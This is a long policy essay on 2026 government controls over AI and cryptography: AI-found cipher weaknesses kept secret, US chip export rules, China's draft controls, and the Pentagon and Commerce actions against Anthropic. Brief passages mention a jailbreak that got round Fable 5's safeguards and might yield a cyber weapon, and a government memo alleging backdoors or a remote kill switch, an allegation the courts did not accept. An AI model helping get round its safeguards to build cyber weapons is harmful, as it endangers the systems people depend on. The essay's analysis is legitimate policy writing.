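On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, and they urged everyone to move to those standards faster.

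Withholding the methods seems right for now. If attackers learned how to break widely used codes before the owners could replace them, nobody could undo the damage. Anthropic also appears to have applied a consistent standard. In July it published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither of which affected any system then in use.

Outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. A hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on new software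 this year cannot tell which notice to give more weight.

Some checks are possible without publication. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about the July findings, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify if it runs in a few hours, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company that wanted to hide its code could instead break a test key chosen by an outside cryptographer. Subtler attacks, which only make encryption somewhat easier to break, are harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what the company says it does. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the new findings, and the agency confirmed that they were novel and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

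Confirming that the weaknesses exist doesn't settle whether the companies are right to withhold them, or for how long. Everyone involved in that decision has their own interests. The NSA might benefit from a delay because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The companies might want to look responsible or keep a research lead. An inventor under a secrecy order can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the joint statement describes no order that anyone could appeal, and gives no date for publication or a new review.

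The companies are also limiting other people's research. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, yet they defend their own search for such attacks as best practice. They even cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. An academic who wants to test a common cipher with one of these models may now be refused, and may be unable to find out whether the refusal is based on a real danger. A company that fails a classified AI benchmark faces a similar problem. Independent cryptographers with access to the methods could review both the secrecy and the refusals, and publish their conclusions without disclosing the details.

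## Export controls and the discretion of the licensing office

Export controls let officials decide which foreigners may have a piece of research, whereas a secrecy order keeps it from nearly everyone. Most of the American rules are public, but outsiders seldom see how officials apply them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential and exempts most export decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. This gives wide discretion to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses most civilian technology.

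### How an American licence works

Suppose an American company wants to sell AI servers to a customer in Thailand. It finds the servers' code on the Commerce Control List and checks whether items with that code need a licence for Thailand. It must also check who the customer is and what the servers are for, since either can trigger a separate licence requirement. If the company has to apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under the regulations, officials must presume refusal for some sales and judge others case by case, so two similar applications can end differently.

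Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A laboratory in California that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, or to software that is already widely available. It could still affect AI research a great deal. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories as high as 70 per cent, though some of those people are citizens or permanent residents.

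BIS can also write to a single company and tell it, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, needs no public rule and takes effect at once. Speed is an advantage because a public proposal to restrict a chip would give Chinese buyers months to stockpile it. But competitors and courts may not know that the letter exists, and nobody outside can check whether BIS has treated similar companies alike. In August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, a letter restricting sales of its best chips to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule. The public learned of the letter because Nvidia had to warn its shareholders, which a privately owned laboratory might not have to do.

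### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, the State Department licensed exports of encryption software as munitions, on the same list as tanks. The government's reason was that strong encryption abroad would make it harder for the National Security Agency to read foreign messages. For ordinary commercial software, officials generally approved only keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but a 40-bit key was short enough that in 1997 a graduate student found one in three and a half hours on a network of university computers.

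Officials also used licences to press companies to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. From the end of 1996, companies that promised to develop it could export somewhat stronger 56-bit products for two years. Congress had not required key recovery in products sold to Americans, but companies disliked making separate domestic and foreign versions, so an export condition could influence both.

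Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, was one of two academics who challenged the controls in court. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and it told him the program was a munition. It also classified his paper explaining the idea as a munition, and reversed that decision only after he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It objected mainly to the officials' discretion. They could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge.

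Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls by then, said he could export a printed chapter containing code but would need a licence to send the same code electronically. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed with Junger that the First Amendment protects source code.

Neither ruling ended the controls. The court in Bernstein's case withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the court in Junger's case sent it back to a lower court without striking down the rules. By then the government had relaxed the rules. In January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review, and let people publish source code online if they notified officials.

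The lawsuits probably contributed to this, along with many other factors. Software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and other countries were reluctant to adopt equally strict rules. The security argument had also weakened, because anyone abroad could already obtain strong encryption. Weak export-grade encryption remained in some software after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it.

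### Satellites after 1999

Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped find out why. A House committee later concluded that their advice had made Chinese rockets, and potentially missiles, more reliable. Critics also alleged that President Clinton had loosened satellite controls to please Loral's chairman, a large Democratic donor, though nobody proved it. Congress responded by taking the decision away from the president and requiring the State Department, from March 1999, to license every commercial satellite and its parts as munitions, even for sale to allies.

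The industry blamed this law for a collapse in its market share. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. By another, it fell only from about four-fifths to a half. The estimates differ partly because they count different things and start at different dates. The law's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the telecommunications crash after 2000, which cut demand for satellites, and of mergers that strengthened European manufacturers. But one European company advertised satellites free of American parts, which suggests that at least some customers were avoiding the licences.

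The law served a security purpose but covered far more than that purpose required. In 2012 the Defense and State departments reported that most communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's list without harming national security. Congress agreed, and the change took effect in 2014. Because the law had removed the discretion that presidents could have used to grant favours, officials had been unable to correct the overbroad rule for fifteen years.

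### AI chips from 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

When BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said that China was using them to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons and monitor its citizens. The controls cost American companies a lot of business, so they are hard to explain as a favour to industry. But the government also had a broader aim. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Keeping a general lead might mean denying chips even to a Chinese shopping site, which a policy aimed only at the Chinese army could spare.

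Nvidia soon designed chips that fell just within the limits. In October 2023, BIS tightened the limits and began to require licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some closed AI models. It also capped chip purchases by many countries, including friendly ones such as Poland and Switzerland.

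The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and allied governments. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, since the caps may have been a mistake, but a government mainly concerned with security would have wanted a replacement quickly. BIS promised a new regime without deciding what it would contain, and did not formally repeal most of the old rule until November 2026.

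This left companies unsure which of the older controls still applied. Quartz (2026) reports concern that Chinese AI companies had used the uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance issued a year after the announcement, BIS (2026) said that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. If so, a clearer announcement in 2025 could have prevented the confusion.

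### Licences in return for payments

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 to satisfy the earlier limits. By August the government had changed its mind. Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales of certain chips to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

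Officials justified allowing the sales by saying that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called the H20 controls a negotiating chip in trade talks with China. The first two reasons concern the balance of technological power, but a trade bargain is a different purpose, even if it brings the country something valuable.

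In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, this time with the government taking a 25 per cent share. By BIS's measure of processing power, it is more than six times as powerful as the H20, so the argument that the H20 was a weak chip did not apply to the H200. A rule that took effect in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the seller must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them, including remotely, and certify that American customers have enough supply. The government arranged to collect its share through a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

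The testing and customer checks serve a security purpose, but the payment doesn't. If the Chinese army could use a chip to design weapons, it could still do so after the US Treasury had taken a quarter of the price. If the chip is harmless, there was no security reason to block it. The legality of the payments is doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids BIS to charge for considering a licence. The payments also give the government a reason to approve sales, since refusing a $10 billion order would cost it $2.5 billion.

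### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one in another country. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other states under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s, which is a tiny fraction of a frontier data centre. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

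BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. This reason fits the original purpose well, since a rented chip can train the same model as a purchased one. However, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

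The rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. According to Stan, Huang had admitted an affair with a former executive of a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a similar account from the *Wall Street Journal*, though the *Journal* also describes the rule as long awaited. The scandal may therefore explain the rule's timing better than its contents.

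Some of the details favour particular companies. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips bound for Brazil or four South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia, now need a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. This gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over Malaysian ones. The American government can inspect and punish American firms more easily, which is a fair security reason for the difference, but the exemption would also suit a government that only wanted to help those firms. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The same chips can train other models, so officials would need to monitor the data centres that run these systems.

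### Whether the chip controls worked

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Liang had little reason to make American policy look effective, so this is fairly good evidence that the controls hurt.

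Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls failed because the gap narrowed anyway. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models, Chinese models with downloadable weights rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But people may choose these models because they are cheap, so their popularity is weak evidence of which country has the most capable models. Nor does a narrowing gap show that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them.

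The controls also had many gaps. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and which BIS restricted in 2023. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to tell how much of the controls' intended effect survived.

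Graylin and Rosenwasser make a better point about incentives. After Washington approved the H200 for export to China, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that they would buy Chinese chips. If the controls led Beijing to avoid depending on American suppliers, they may have slowed Chinese AI for a few years but strengthened the Chinese chip industry for much longer. There is hardly any public evidence on whether the controls held back the Chinese armed forces, which was their main stated purpose.

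### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce invited comments for a month and exempted technology already published as open source or in academic papers. Meanwhile, exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, including transfers already under way.

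| Question | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Do the controls cover published research? | Generally no | No |
| Is using a model over the internet an export? | Disputed; the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 treated it as one | No |
| Does sharing technology with a foreigner at home count? | Yes, as a deemed export | Not among the listed transfers |
| Can officials extend a duty by notice? | Yes, by "is informed" letter | Yes, the ministry can require registration in further cases |
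| When can the public comment? | On the remote-access rule, after it took effect | Before the final list, but after registration began |

The exemption for public research covers work that is already public, but a laboratory that wants to release a new model still has to deal with the ministry. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. The draft would ban exports of AI techniques for generating malicious code and restrict exports of those for finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry told 谢 and 黄 that the controls would keep AI under human control and stop hostile groups from using it to attack vital infrastructure.

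The controls also serve an economic purpose. The same draft covers advanced solar cells, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a Chinese professor who says the list also protects the country's economic interests. Chinese companies lead the world in some of the listed solar technology, which gives China a commercial reason to keep it at home.

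玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, praises the draft in the post *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* for setting measurable limits, including 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. The first two are easy to check. The ranking is less predictable, because a company's legal position could change when a foreign rival releases a better model. Models trained on sensitive national data face controls whatever their size, and officials would have more discretion over these.

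The account also says officials consulted leading companies in advance and adopted many of their suggestions. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration within a week of the announcement. This suggests the system isn't yet blocking the best-known companies, but it doesn't show how officials would treat a company that had offended the government.

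### What kept officials in check

Industry pressure did the most to loosen American controls, helping to end the encryption limits, the satellite law and the Diffusion Rule. But companies lobby to protect their sales, whether or not a control is protecting anyone. They can also make bargains that a researcher cannot. Nvidia could offer the government a share of its revenue, but Bernstein had nothing to sell, so he had to go to court.

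The courts were most useful where a control restricted what people could publish. They forced officials to defend their discretion in public, and the government changed the encryption rules before a court could issue a final ruling against it. Similar free-speech arguments might protect a researcher who wants to publish a training method. They would do little for a company that wants to ship chips, because chips aren't speech. The 2018 act also makes an ordinary legal challenge to a licence refusal very hard.

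Seeking allies' agreement helps the United States avoid ineffective controls. If other countries sell the same product freely, a unilateral control reduces sales and protects little, as the United States found with encryption and probably with satellites. Allies' objections also counted against the Diffusion Rule. But allied governments will rarely object when an American official mistreats an American laboratory, so seeking their agreement does little to prevent that kind of mistake.

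Published rules with numerical limits protect best against favouritism, because a rejected applicant can compare its case with others. The US Bureau of Industry and Security weakened that protection when it restricted chips by private letter and suspended a rule by announcement. But fixed rules can become outdated, as the satellite law shows, so a good rule also needs a date by which officials must review it.

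## The 2026 orders against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government twice used national-security powers against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In March the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could still train models, run experiments and publish results, so neither action was strictly a research limit. But the June order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign researchers, and both actions show how American officials can use broad powers against an AI company that has publicly disagreed with them.

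### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the restrictions were in force, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

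That autumn the Pentagon asked to be allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to wage war without human control, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. The Pentagon answered that the law and elected leaders should determine how the armed forces use their tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. That is a reasonable position for a military. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

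On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the armed forces.

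Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close". As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two laws, two rulings

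Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
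| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. The government relied entirely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned of hidden backdoors and said Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by trying to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

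The D.C. Circuit saw the risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could build its restrictions into a future model, because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully arranging or controlling something.

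Suppose a manufacturer openly limits its military trucks to 60 miles per hour because it thinks higher speeds are unsafe. Under the 2010 law, it would be hard to call the manufacturer an adversary subverting the truck. On the majority's reading of the 2018 law, the manufacturer has manipulated the truck's design in a way that denies the army a function, so the army could exclude the manufacturer as a supply-chain risk.

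Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reading makes some practical sense, since an army needs to know before an operation what its software will refuse to do. But it leaves a supplier with very few terms it can safely insist on.

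The courts disagreed about what counts as a risk because the two laws define it differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the definitions don't explain why the courts also disagreed about the government's reasons for acting. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. This may be partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. A dispute over one contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it can hardly explain why contractors should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

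The government later retreated from that position. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers told Lin the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work. Lin still set aside the broader ban and the steps other agencies had taken to follow Trump's order. The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

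The outcome of both cases could still change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against an earlier injunction by Lin was still open in October.

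### A voluntary process for new models

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave only selected organisations access, so that they could fix their systems first. The White House briefly considered requiring a licence for such models. Kevin Hassett, its chief economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new medicines.

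Trump chose a voluntary process instead. In an executive order on 2 June, he directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. Classified tests of a model's hacking ability would determine whether the framework covered it. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after technology executives and some of the president's own advisers objected. This is evidence of industry influence, but it doesn't show regulatory capture, because a shorter review isn't necessarily worse for the public.

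The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, notes in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the order made three agencies, including the National Security Agency, jointly responsible for the tests but gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role. It also asks what would happen if the government and a developer still disagreed after the 30 days. Since the process was voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead.

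The framework was due on 1 August. It is unclear whether the agencies finished it on time. Even if they did, outsiders could not check the threshold because the tests are classified.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted on its own to restrict foreigners' access to two models Anthropic had just released. Fable 5 was a public model with safeguards against dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 was a more capable model for approved users. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could access either model. The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

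The order was a confidential "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. An early account, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* by the export lawyer Loveless, refers instead to a "verbal directive". PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* adds that the government had threatened to prosecute Anthropic.

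The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser until March, gave the fullest public defence of the decision. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak and that it could yield a working cyber weapon. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's defence alongside Anthropic's account. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risk itself and had not simply reacted to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

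Loveless finds this case persuasive. If officials believe foreigners could obtain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards, because a few weeks of lost sales are easier to put right than an attack on a hospital's computers.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if a flaw of this size justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, the same standard would stop nearly every frontier release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that more than a hundred security and policy experts made a similar case in an open letter. The signatories added that defenders needed the models to find weaknesses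 in their own systems.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But Amodei had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so he could object to the letter without contradicting himself.

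The order's haste is easier to defend if Fable 5, once jailbroken, was more dangerous than the rival models that stayed on sale. Otherwise, the order did little for safety, because an attacker could use another model. The government did not publish the evidence that would settle this. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had tested every model against the same standard. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem.

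The order also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau concluded that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". On 5 June, a week before the order, the administration had directed its own security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the agencies relied on.

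### A private settlement

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The legal restriction therefore lasted 18 days and the public shutdown lasted 19, which is why accounts differ on the length.

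The two sides negotiated in private. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. In an earlier letter, Lutnick also mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Another company could not learn from this what it would have to promise to avoid a shutdown.

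On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names the government had seen. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) does not name the company, but the model was apparently OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company described the restriction as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks.

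In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. That threat makes the process voluntary mostly in name. Kahn argues that the United States now has a mandatory licensing system that it refuses to acknowledge, and quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who says the requirements are secret and constantly changing. The comparison to licensing is partly fair, but under an ordinary licensing law a company could at least read the conditions and apply.

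### Whether access counts as an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The first lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities give the concern about that risk some factual basis, but it knows of no earlier case in which BIS used the second provision to cover every foreigner in the world.

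A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet exports anything, since the user receives answers but not the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law covered such access.

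The government's best reply may be to point to "distillation", in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, remote access looks more like an export. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled engineer can, with effort, recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It would be odd for the rules to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

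Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers another possible justification. The rules define controlled technology broadly enough that a single answer from the model might qualify if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. This is closer to what officials feared, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

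The legal case is strongest for employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. The letter also came closest to limiting research in its effect on these employees. For two weeks Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign researchers could work with Mythos 5, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. The letter could therefore have stopped some research even if the official behind it did not intend to restrict research.

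An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which may leave a judge little to decide.

### The checklist applied

| Question | March designations | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Unlawful under the 2010 law; lawful under the 2018 law unless the full court reverses | Doubtful, especially for remote users |
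| Mandate | Congress passed both laws, but mainly to stop hostile sabotage | Congress authorised export controls, but probably not for remote access |
| Competence | Michael's memo relied on a backdoor that the government later stopped alleging | The Commerce Department has expert testers, but their findings are secret |
| Relevant reasons | Courts disagree about the motive | Disputed; similar models stayed on sale |
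| Openness | Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it sued | The public saw the letter through a leak, and the settlement was private |
| Challenge | Independent courts, with opposite results | A lawsuit was possible, but negotiation ended the order first |
| Revision | Congress was considering a change to the law in July | Lutnick could end the order at will, and did |
| Acceptance | 149 former judges and some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic | More than a hundred experts objected |

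The March measures do worst on the criterion of relevant reasons. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in February, and by April senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, and the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every contractor looks like political misuse. The narrower decision to stop using Claude has an ordinary explanation, which is that the buyer wanted a term the seller would not accept.

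There is less evidence of misuse in June. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. The government lifted the order within three weeks and says it had asked for a repair before issuing it. Hegseth's public celebration of the order gives some reason for suspicion, as do reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. But caution or honest error could explain the letter at least as well as a grudge could. Lutnick could have made the innocent explanations easier to believe by publishing a standard and applying it to GPT-5.5.

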